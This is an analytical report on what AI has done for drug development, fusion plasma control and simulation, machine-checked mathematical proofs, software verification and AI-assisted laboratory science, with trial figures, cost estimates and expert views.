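Rentosertib is a better test of AI, because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. Insilico developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company's AI identified a protein called TNIK as a target and then generated a molecule to block it. Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a candidate, and then gave the drug to 78 healthy volunteers in a Phase I trial.

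A small Phase II trial (Phase IIa) followed, with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned them in roughly equal numbers to 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients could stay on their usual medicines. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on 60 mg and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

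The trial mainly tested safety, and each group had only about 18 patients. The uncertainty range for the rise on the highest dose is 10.9 to 185.9 ml, so the real effect might be tiny or very large. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

The first patient in the Phase III trial of rentosertib received the drug in September 2026. The trial will compare it with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, with each patient treated for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029. AI probably saved Insilico between one and four and a half years at the beginning, but this trial alone will take about three years.

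Results may come sooner for GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines. Two Phase III trials are due to enrol 786 people each, with main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029. The company says it optimised the antibody with AI, but other drug makers were already working on its target, TSLP.

### The drugs that companies dropped

In May 2025, Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, stopped three programmes, including its lead drug, REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain. An early Phase II trial had suggested that the drug worked, but the effect did not last. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that it did not get beyond an early trial.

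These were bets on biology, as was BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293, which missed its efficacy goals in 2023. The company then cut up to 180 jobs. Other drugs failed in Phase I, where AI is supposed to help most. Exscientia and its partner produced DSP-1181 after less than 12 months of early research, and in January 2020 it became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The partner abandoned it two years later. In August 2025 Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921, a cancer drug, after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.

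About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so a list of failed AI drugs does not show that they do worse than others. But the failures are evidence that discovering a drug quickly is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Recursion still has a drug in Phase II that reduced intestinal polyps by a median of 43 per cent after 13 weeks in patients with an inherited disease.

### Can AI predict which drugs will work?

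Santoro argues that drugs fail either because the molecule is wrong or because the biological idea behind it is wrong, and that AI has largely solved only the molecule problem. Investors have put most of their money into that problem. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion in AI drug companies this decade. Santoro expects competition to drive down returns because so many companies can now generate molecules. A company that could predict whether a drug will help patients would be worth far more.

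Such predictions are valuable to investors. Novartis lost $30 billion of market value in September 2026 when del-desiran, its drug for a rare muscle disease, failed a late-stage trial. A Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, had predicted in July that the benefit would be insignificant, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026), a Reuters report. The start-up simulates patients who match a trial's entry rules and models the drug's effect on them. It shared forecasts of several high-profile trials with Reuters before the results came out, and five of the six trials that have reported went as it predicted.

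Coin flips would get at least five out of six right about 11 per cent of the time, and a well-informed analyst would do better. The start-up sells forecasts, so it had an incentive to choose trials it felt sure about. But it made its predictions before the results were known, so they are stronger evidence than a model's performance on old trials. A few dozen more such predictions would be enough to settle the question.

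Published models for predicting trial success are less impressive in Phase II, the phase that matters most. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reviews several, including HINT, which predicts success from a drug's structure, the disease and the trial's entry rules. HINT's F1 score was 0.665 in Phase I, 0.620 in Phase II and 0.847 in Phase III. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes the model found. If 40 per cent of trials succeed, a model that always predicts success scores 0.57, so HINT's Phase II score could be only slightly better than using no model.

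Even a mediocre model could help if companies used it early. Suppose a model keeps 80 per cent of the drugs that would pass Phase II and rejects 60 per cent of those that would fail. Of 100 candidates, it keeps 32 of the 40 good ones and 24 of the 60 bad ones, so the Phase II success rate rises from 40 to 57 per cent. At the same trial costs as before, using the model before Phase I cuts the cost per approval from $145 million to about $114 million. Using it after Phase I cuts the cost only to about $136 million, because the company has already paid for Phase I trials.

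The model also rejects one good drug in five. A company can make up for that by starting with 125 candidates instead of 100, which is much easier if AI has made candidates cheap. Cheap molecule design would therefore become more valuable once somebody could predict efficacy, and Santoro's "cheap end" might be a necessary part of the larger gain.

### Why efficacy is hard to learn

A model needs examples similar to the problem it is meant to solve, and biology has few of them. Shaywitz says the same experiment in the same type of cell can give different results in two laboratories, and results in cells may not carry over to patients. More data doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Shaywitz uses the term "predictive validity" for how well an early measurement predicts what will happen to patients. He takes the term from Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research.

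Feedback is also slow, because researchers testing a drug for a disease like Alzheimer's have to wait for the patients' condition to change. Koller thinks AI will eventually transform medicine, but she doesn't think scientists already know enough biology for a clever AI to find the cures. She expects that without better data, AI will mostly produce failures faster.

She does not think researchers need a complete model of the human body first. They could measure how human cells and tissues respond when disturbed, and build models of particular diseases. Strong genetic evidence that a target drives a disease already improves a drug's odds considerably. Better measurements could also show sooner whether a drug is working, so companies could end failing trials early. Jayanth reports in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that BCG's researchers also expect gains in Phases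 II and III as AI companies put more effort into choosing targets.

Investors disagree about how much AI can improve drug development. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Axios that AI will "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once there is more data on cells and populations and regulations are reformed. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital fears that AI will handle only the easy parts of trials, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA, and that recruiting patients at hundreds of sites will remain as slow as before.

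Moderna and Merck use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour their melanoma vaccine should target, and the vaccine succeeded in a Phase III trial in 2026. Primack and Rychlewski see this as using AI to make decisions about individual patients rather than to develop drugs generally.

Scannell also points out that a company can patent a new molecule and keep much of its value, but a reliable early test of whether drugs work may help its competitors just as much. Shaywitz, who worked on such tests at Merck, recalls that teams needed a great deal of evidence before they would drop a drug because of one, and regulators ask for more before they accept one as a substitute for waiting for patients' outcomes. Companies may therefore spend too little on the data that efficacy models need, even though society would gain a lot from it. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public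 funders and groups of companies share the cost.

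## Can AI bring commercial fusion power closer?

AI has helped physicists control fusion plasmas and simulate them faster, mostly through specialised models. The bigger obstacles are materials, fuel and repairs, and overcoming them requires machines that nobody has built yet. Even if the fusion companies meet their schedules, they will earn little from electricity before the mid-2030s.

### Energy gain

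Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which must be heated above 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Most private investment goes to machines that hold the plasma with magnets, usually tokamaks, which have a doughnut-shaped chamber. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California instead fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule.

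Physicists measure progress by the energy gain, *Q*:

*Q* = fusion energy released / energy delivered to the fuel

In December 2022, NIF became the first facility to exceed a *Q* of 1. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, so *Q* was about 1.5. But the lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). A power station that turned 40 per cent of the fusion energy into electricity would have produced 1.3 megajoules, or 0.3 per cent of what the lasers used.

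A plant's electricity output, divided by the electricity it uses to heat the fuel, is roughly

*Q* × *a* × *b*

where *a* is the share of that electricity that reaches the fuel and *b* is the share of the fusion energy that becomes electricity. For NIF, *a* was about 0.005, so with *b* at 0.4 a plant would need a *Q* above 500 to break even. If lasers could deliver 10 per cent of the electricity they draw, it would break even at 25, and at 100 it could sell three-quarters of its output. NIF's purpose is mainly weapons research, so efficiency was never its aim.

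A laser plant would also have to fire as often as ten times a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). Ten shots a second like the one in 2022 would produce only about 13 megawatts of electricity, before subtracting what the lasers use.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed its SPARC tokamak to exceed a *Q* of 10. If *a* and *b* are both 0.4, a *Q* of 10 returns 1.6 units of electricity for each unit used for heating, and the plant also needs electricity for its pumps and cooling. SPARC will not generate electricity, but CFS plans to do so with a later plant, ARC.

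A commercial plant therefore has to pass four milestones:

1. The fuel releases more energy than it receives. Only NIF has done this, for less than a nanosecond at a time.
2. The whole plant generates more electricity than it uses.
3. The plant runs reliably for months and makes its own tritium.
4. Customers pay enough for the electricity to cover the cost of building the plant.

### What engineers still have to solve

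| Problem | What is missing | Mainly a problem of |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | Plasma that stays hot and stable for hours | Computation, then data from larger machines |
| Neutron damage | Materials that last for years inside a reactor | Data, which requires new test facilities |
| Tritium | A system that makes more tritium than the plant burns | Construction and data |
| Maintenance | Quick replacement of radioactive parts | Construction |
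| Cost per kilowatt | A plant that can compete with other power stations | Construction |

Alain Bécoulet is chief scientist of ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France. He expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most. Grid operators need continuous output, so he sees no way to sell such power.

Neutrons carry about 80 per cent of the energy released when deuterium and tritium fuse, and they damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. Few facilities can produce neutrons as intense and energetic as a fusion plant would, as Agnello, Brooks and colleagues explain in *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* (2026). A model that predicts how steel will age in a reactor therefore has very little data to train on.

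A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power all year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and frees one neutron, which can make a new tritium nucleus if it hits lithium in a surrounding layer called the blanket. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the blanket also needs a material that multiplies them. Researchers have bred tritium only in laboratory conditions.

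Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that a failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a whole fusion plant for months of repairs. AI could help engineers design parts that fail less often, but they will have to run a reactor to learn how often parts actually fail.

### How a neural network learned to hold a plasma

Operators shape a tokamak's plasma by changing the voltages on the magnetic coils around it. Engineers normally calculate the coil currents in advance, then design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work for each new shape.

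Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced those controllers with one neural network. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained it by trial and error in a simulator. The network earned a higher score the closer it kept the plasma to a target the designer chose. During training, they varied the plasma's properties and added measurement noise and delays so that the network would not depend on a perfect simulator.

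They then ran the network, without further training, on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a chamber 1.5 metres high. A conventional controller started each plasma, and after a fraction of a second the network took over, setting the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

In the basic test, the researchers aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the shape within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. The network also held a tall, narrow plasma, which keeps heat in well but drifts up or down very easily. Without control, a small displacement would have grown about 2.7-fold every 0.7 milliseconds, and the network could act about seven times in that interval.

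In another test, the AI controller held two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but only with much more engineering, so the main benefit was faster design. Each experiment was short, and none addressed neutron damage or tritium.

### Avoiding instability

A tearing instability breaks the plasma's magnetic structure and lets heat escape. It can cause a disruption, in which operators lose the plasma altogether. A few disruptions could permanently damage parts of ITER, so operators need to prevent the instability rather than react to it.

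Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, tested a controller on DIII-D, a large tokamak in San Diego. They already had a model that estimated the risk of an instability from measurements of the plasma, and they used it as the training simulator. The score was

*R* = β if *T* < *k*, and *R* = *k* − *T* otherwise

where β is the plasma pressure, *T* is the predicted risk 25 milliseconds ahead and *k* is the highest acceptable risk. With *k* at 0.5, a pressure of 2.2 and a risk of 0.45 scores 2.2. If the risk rises to 0.6, the score falls to −0.1 however high the pressure is. The controller therefore learned to raise the pressure until the risk came close to the limit. It could change the heating power and one feature of the plasma's shape.

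| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional control, pressure target 2.3 | Instability at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| Conventional control, pressure target 1.7 | Stable, but at lower pressure |
| AI, *k* = 0.2 | Instability at 5.5 seconds |
| AI, *k* = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| AI, *k* = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, but with the risk staying high |

The most cautious AI setting failed because the controller had already cut the heating to the lowest level the operators allowed, so it could not cut further when the risk rose suddenly. The researchers had not included that limit in the simulator used for training.

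Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. A few experiments can show that the controller works but not how often it fails, and a power plant would need a very low failure rate. The model was trained to estimate risk on data from past experiments, including ones that went wrong. ITER can tolerate few such failures, so it will have to rely on data from smaller machines whose plasmas behave differently.

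Shutting down safely is also difficult, because the plasma can become unstable as its current falls. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) applied a learned model to this problem in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*. Agnello and colleagues describe work at MIT that combined neural networks with a physics simulation and needed only a few hundred past experiments for training. Using known physics reduces the data a model needs, which may be the best way around the shortage of data.

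### TORAX and the SPARC digital twin

Detailed plasma simulations can take hours on a supercomputer. TORAX, a simulator that DeepMind released in 2024, calculates how heat, particles and electric current move between the centre of a tokamak plasma and its edge. It mostly uses ordinary physics equations, but a small neural network replaces the slowest part, the turbulence calculation. Its developers checked it against RAPTOR, an established simulator, and the results agreed.

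TORAX can also calculate how the outcome would change if an operator adjusted each setting. With an ordinary simulator, testing 20 settings takes 21 runs, one for the starting point and one for each change. TORAX can get the same information with roughly as much computation as a few runs, so a computer can search for good operating plans much faster. DeepMind and CFS announced in October 2025 that they would use TORAX to plan experiments on SPARC.

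A year later, the US government backed a larger project, a CFS-led digital twin of SPARC. A digital twin is a computer model that its operators keep updating with measurements from the real machine. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the project among 12 sharing $159 million.

*NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the twin will combine three established plasma simulators with faster models trained on their results. The developers want to forecast a complete plasma pulse in under 20 minutes so that physicists can use the forecast to choose settings for the next one. After each pulse, they will compare the forecast with what happened and correct the model. They have not yet demonstrated this speed or accuracy, and they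 plan to test the method on an existing tokamak first because SPARC is still under construction.

If it works, SPARC's physicists will need fewer pulses to find good settings and will face less risk of damaging the machine. But the models were trained on data from other tokamaks and simulations, and SPARC will run at a combination of pressure and magnetic field that none of those machines reached. Agnello and colleagues warn that models can make wrong predictions with high confidence outside the range of their training data. They also note that researchers have often already found the answer they wanted by the time they have run enough simulations to train a fast model.

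### Where language models come in

The controllers on TCV and DIII-D and the turbulence network in TORAX are specialised models. A language model takes seconds to answer, but Agnello and colleagues say plasma control needs responses within milliseconds or less. This supports the sceptics' claim that general AI does not make fusion easy, at least for running the reactor.

Language models help fusion researchers search records and documents. At an ITER workshop in April 2026, the project's Simon McIntosh described using AI agents to search decades of records from JET, a retired European tokamak, and work out how its operators had run it. ITER staff also use an assistant called Lucy to find engineering documents in seconds. McIntosh said ITER could use help with construction now. That help might be valuable, since ITER is years late and still unfinished.

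ITER also plans to train a "world model" on data from existing tokamaks and use it to rehearse experiments. Tom Gibbs of NVIDIA pointed out that data is expensive and training cheap for models of physical systems, the reverse of language models. A company with more computing power than its rivals therefore has less of an advantage in fusion than in chatbots.

AI may have helped fusion as much by increasing demand for electricity as by contributing to the research. Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy fusion power if it becomes available, and Google and NVIDIA have invested in fusion companies. American data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12 per cent by 2028, according to some projections.

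### The companies' dates

| Project and milestone | Earlier target | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, full operation | 2035 | 2039 |
| SPARC, *Q* above 1 | 2025 | 2027 |
| ARC, power to the grid | Early 2030s | Early 2030s |
| Helion's Polaris, net electricity | 2024 | "Electricity from fusion", no longer net |
| Helion's Orion, power for Microsoft | 2028 | Initial operations in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

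ITER's original plan was to begin experiments in 2020 at a cost of $10 billion. The Congressional Research Service now estimates the extra cost at $10.4 billion. ITER is a research machine and will never supply electricity.

CFS is closer to a result. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), Shankland wrote on the company's blog in August that SPARC would start running in the coming months and that 13 of CFS's main magnets had performed almost identically in tests. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives ARC's planned output as about 400 megawatts of electricity.

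Helion, a company in Washington State, fuses fuel in short magnetic pulses and aims to collect electricity directly from the expanding plasma. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company has removed from its website a prediction that its Orion plant would produce electricity by 2028. Helion's public affairs director said that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts that year. Helion received two state licences for Orion in June (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026), so regulation is not the main obstacle.

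Two physicists have questioned whether Helion's method can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. The design also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably would not. Helion replies that it can recover electricity more efficiently than older estimates assume, and before the nuclei cool. A published measurement of Polaris's electricity input and output would test these claims better than further calculations.

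Investors remain keen on fusion. The data company PitchBook counted $3.8 billion of investment in fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that Helion raised $465 million in June and added $35 million in September. CFS says its $4 billion is about 30 per cent of everything the industry has raised, which implies a total of around $13 billion, about what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in a week.

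Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that by the late 2030s a pilot plant could generate more electricity than it uses. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and thinks a commercial reactor is more likely around mid-century. Most companies in a 2025 industry survey expected a commercially viable plant by 2035.

Part of this disagreement is about what "commercial" means. If ARC sends power to Google in 2033 but breaks down often and loses money, CFS could say it had met its target and Cowley could call ARC a pilot plant. Cowley's definition is the useful one for an investor. He also has less incentive to be optimistic than companies that have to raise money. Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. In 1971 the physicist Richard Post predicted that fusion would be economically viable by 1990.

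AI could shorten this schedule by helping physicists find stable operating conditions sooner. It can do less to shorten Cowley's ten years of testing, because that testing is meant to find out which parts wear out.

### When could fusion earn money?

In *The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (2024), the MIT Energy Initiative assumed in its main scenario that a fusion plant would cost about $8,000 per kilowatt in 2050 and $4,300 in 2100. Its estimates of fusion's share of the world's electricity in 2100 ranged from under 10 per cent to about half, depending mostly on cost.

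The earlier formula for repaying data centres converts these costs into a price. With a 10 per cent cost of capital and a thirty-year life, a plant must earn the following per kilowatt-hour, before paying for staff, fuel and repairs.

| Construction cost per kilowatt | Running 85% of the time | Running 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 11.4 cents | 19.4 cents |
| $4,300 | 6.1 cents | 10.4 cents |

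Reliability matters almost as much as construction cost. If AI prevented enough disruptions and damage to raise a plant's running time from 50 to 85 per cent, the electricity price the plant needed to cover its costs would fall by about two-fifths. This is probably the most valuable thing plasma control could do for fusion's economics, although long repairs for other reasons could cancel the gain.

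Running at 85 per cent of capacity, ARC would generate about 3 terawatt-hours a year. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the price assumed earlier for data centres, that would bring in about $240 million. If ARC cost $8,000 per kilowatt to build, repaying that would take about $340 million a year. Google might pay extra for constant low-carbon power, but a first plant could easily cost more than $8,000 per kilowatt.

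Since most of the projects have already slipped by years, a reasonable guess is that fusion companies will first sell electricity in the mid-2030s, at a loss, and that plants will start to repay their costs in the 2040s at the earliest. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and supplying 10 per cent of that would take about 134 plants the size of ARC. If the number of plants doubled every four years, which would be fast for such large projects, growing from one to 134 would take 28 years. Fusion would then reach the 10 per cent share in about 2060 if the first plant opens in 2032, or in the late 2070s if it opens in 2050, and income that distant is worth very little to an investor today.

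## Do hard scientific problems yield to language models?

Language models have solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, so the sceptics' claim that general AI does not make hard problems easy is false for at least one kind of problem. In laboratory science they have made useful suggestions and produced a few good results, but they have achieved nothing comparable. Much of the difference comes from how long it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a proof in hours, but a biologist may need weeks to test one idea in cells.

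### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which can take experts years. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do most of this checking. The author writes every definition and step as code, and a small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they intended. Once they have, they can trust the proof without trusting its author. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this lets researchers rely on AI-written proofs.

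The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he did not publish an ordinary paper. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge set the direction and Claude proposed the crucial chain of steps.

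Volunteers finished checking the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day. They confirmed that the code compiled, used the accepted statement of the hypothesis, proved exactly that statement, and did not exploit a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the volunteers tested for such an exploit by running several independently written checkers. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

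*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files of the proof, which found no errors. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version about 76,000 lines long, less than 1/200 the length of the original, and it passed the same kind of tests. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to it still relies on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove.

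In the 3SUM result, people did more of the work after the discovery. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and nobody had managed to lower the exponent. Finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that neither exponent could fall, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems must be slow too.

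Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*) refute the assumptions that 3SUM takes essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, which adapts a 1982 method for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers by skipping the steps that only produce unwanted entries. The two researchers had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm and wrote a readable paper, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert many such problems into one another, so the one algorithm sped up all of them.

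OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can get even slightly closer to the best answer than the standard technique does. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

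The Unique Games proof comes with a Lean certificate, but some of the other results don't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards a proof of the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but thought there was a lot to learn from it.

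| Result | What the model did | What people did | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Found much of the argument and helped write it in Lean | Alpöge chose the approach and guided months of work | Several independent proof checkers |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Discovered the algorithm and wrote the Lean proof | Simplified, strengthened and explained it | Lean, and a readable paper |
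| Unique Games Conjecture | Produced the proof | Set the problem; experts are still studying the proof | Lean |
| 123 software libraries | Wrote the proofs and fixed some bugs | Anthropic and its partner Theorem ran the project | Machine-checked proofs |

Companies can also justify spending heavily on the search for a solution when the result is easy to check. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem proved that, under the equations for fluid flow, a smooth motion can develop an infinite value in a finite time. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 agents. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours, and that translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17.

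It is less clear who deserves credit for that result. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year, using both companies' models. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work. He asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their sessions with its coding agent, and says he got no answer. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on the answer, but the 88 hours may understate how much human work contributed to it.

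These results surprised expert forecasters. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that they had given a 10 per cent chance that, by the end of the year, anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A sceptic who says a problem is too hard for language models should therefore expect to be wrong fairly often, at least where computers can check the answer.

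AI companies announce the problems their models happen to solve, which may be the easy ones. This is a reasonable worry about a list of hundreds of results, but a weaker one about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the great test. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point.

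### Software that cannot crash

Programmers can use the same technique to prove facts about software, which is called formal verification. A proof covers every input of the kind it describes, while a test covers only the inputs someone tries. Formal verification used to be too slow for almost all software. The best-known example, verifying the core of an operating system called seL4, took 20 person-years.

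In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

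The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof covers the system's whole behaviour and the new ones cover narrower properties. A program with no memory errors can still add up an invoice wrongly. Someone also has to write down the property to prove, and a mistake there produces a valid proof of the wrong property. Such mistakes are easier to avoid for "never crashes" than for "treats customers fairly". Even so, this practical problem was hard because it took so much expert labour, and a language model has greatly reduced the labour needed.

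### Ideas that need an experiment

Language models can propose answers in biology as quickly as in mathematics, but somebody then has to test them. Several groups have built systems of language-model agents that read the literature, propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes the best known, Google's AI co-scientist. Its agents rank hypotheses in a tournament, then combine and improve the winners before a scientist sees them.

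Researchers tested existing drugs that Google's AI co-scientist had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. KIRA6, one of three suggested drugs with no earlier evidence for that disease, stopped leukaemia cells growing in the laboratory. In a study of liver scarring led by Gary Peltz at Stanford, the system proposed three types of drug target. Drugs for two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue, while drugs for two targets that Peltz had chosen himself did not.

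That comparison is the most useful part of the study, since most of these projects have no human results to compare against, but it covers only five targets. If the AI had no advantage and two of the five were going to work anyway, both would have been on the AI's list by chance 30 per cent of the time.

The third test involved no new experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. The co-scientist gave the same explanation within two days. New Scientist later pointed out that a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group, which the system had been given, already contained much of the idea. Penadés replied that the pieces were public but nobody had put them together. Putting them together is valuable, but a smaller achievement than the headlines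 suggested.

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, went further with Robin, which also analyses results and proposes the next experiment. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People tested a first batch of drugs, and Robin analysed the data. In a later round, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan, increased the clearing about 7.5-fold. The project took about two and a half months.

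Here too the novelty is open to dispute. Researchers had already studied drugs of the same class for a related form of the disease, so a specialist might have thought of ripasudil. The test used cells in a dish, so the drug would still need clinical trials for this disease.

In November 2025 FutureHouse's spin-off, Edison Scientific, released a successor system called Kosmos, which works on a data set for up to twelve hours and writes a report. Independent scientists judged 79 per cent of the statements in a sample of its reports to be accurate. About 86 per cent of the statements based on data analysis were accurate, but only about 58 per cent of those interpreting the findings were. Interpretations are also harder for readers to check than analyses, which they can rerun.

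Some systems combine language models with specialised ones. One is the Virtual Lab, described by Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues in 2025. Its language-model agents took the roles of a research team and chose existing protein models to design small antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19. Of the 92 designs the researchers tested, more than 90 per cent could be produced in usable form, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus.

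Hit rates like these depend heavily on how demanding the researchers' goal is. The designers, who had two hits out of 92, wanted a new molecule with two properties, while the liver team, which had two out of three, was choosing among drugs that already existed.

### Automated laboratories

If experiments are the bottleneck, robots might relieve it. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues built the A-Lab to make new inorganic materials. Software chose the recipes, using models trained on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The team reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work.

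Chemists disputed this almost immediately. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The robots had worked as planned, but the automated system identified their products by comparing X-ray patterns with predicted ones, and the critics found that it often did this badly. They thought that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed.

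In a 2026 project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The cost of making the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the $698 of the best published method. People still prepared the chemicals and monitored the equipment.

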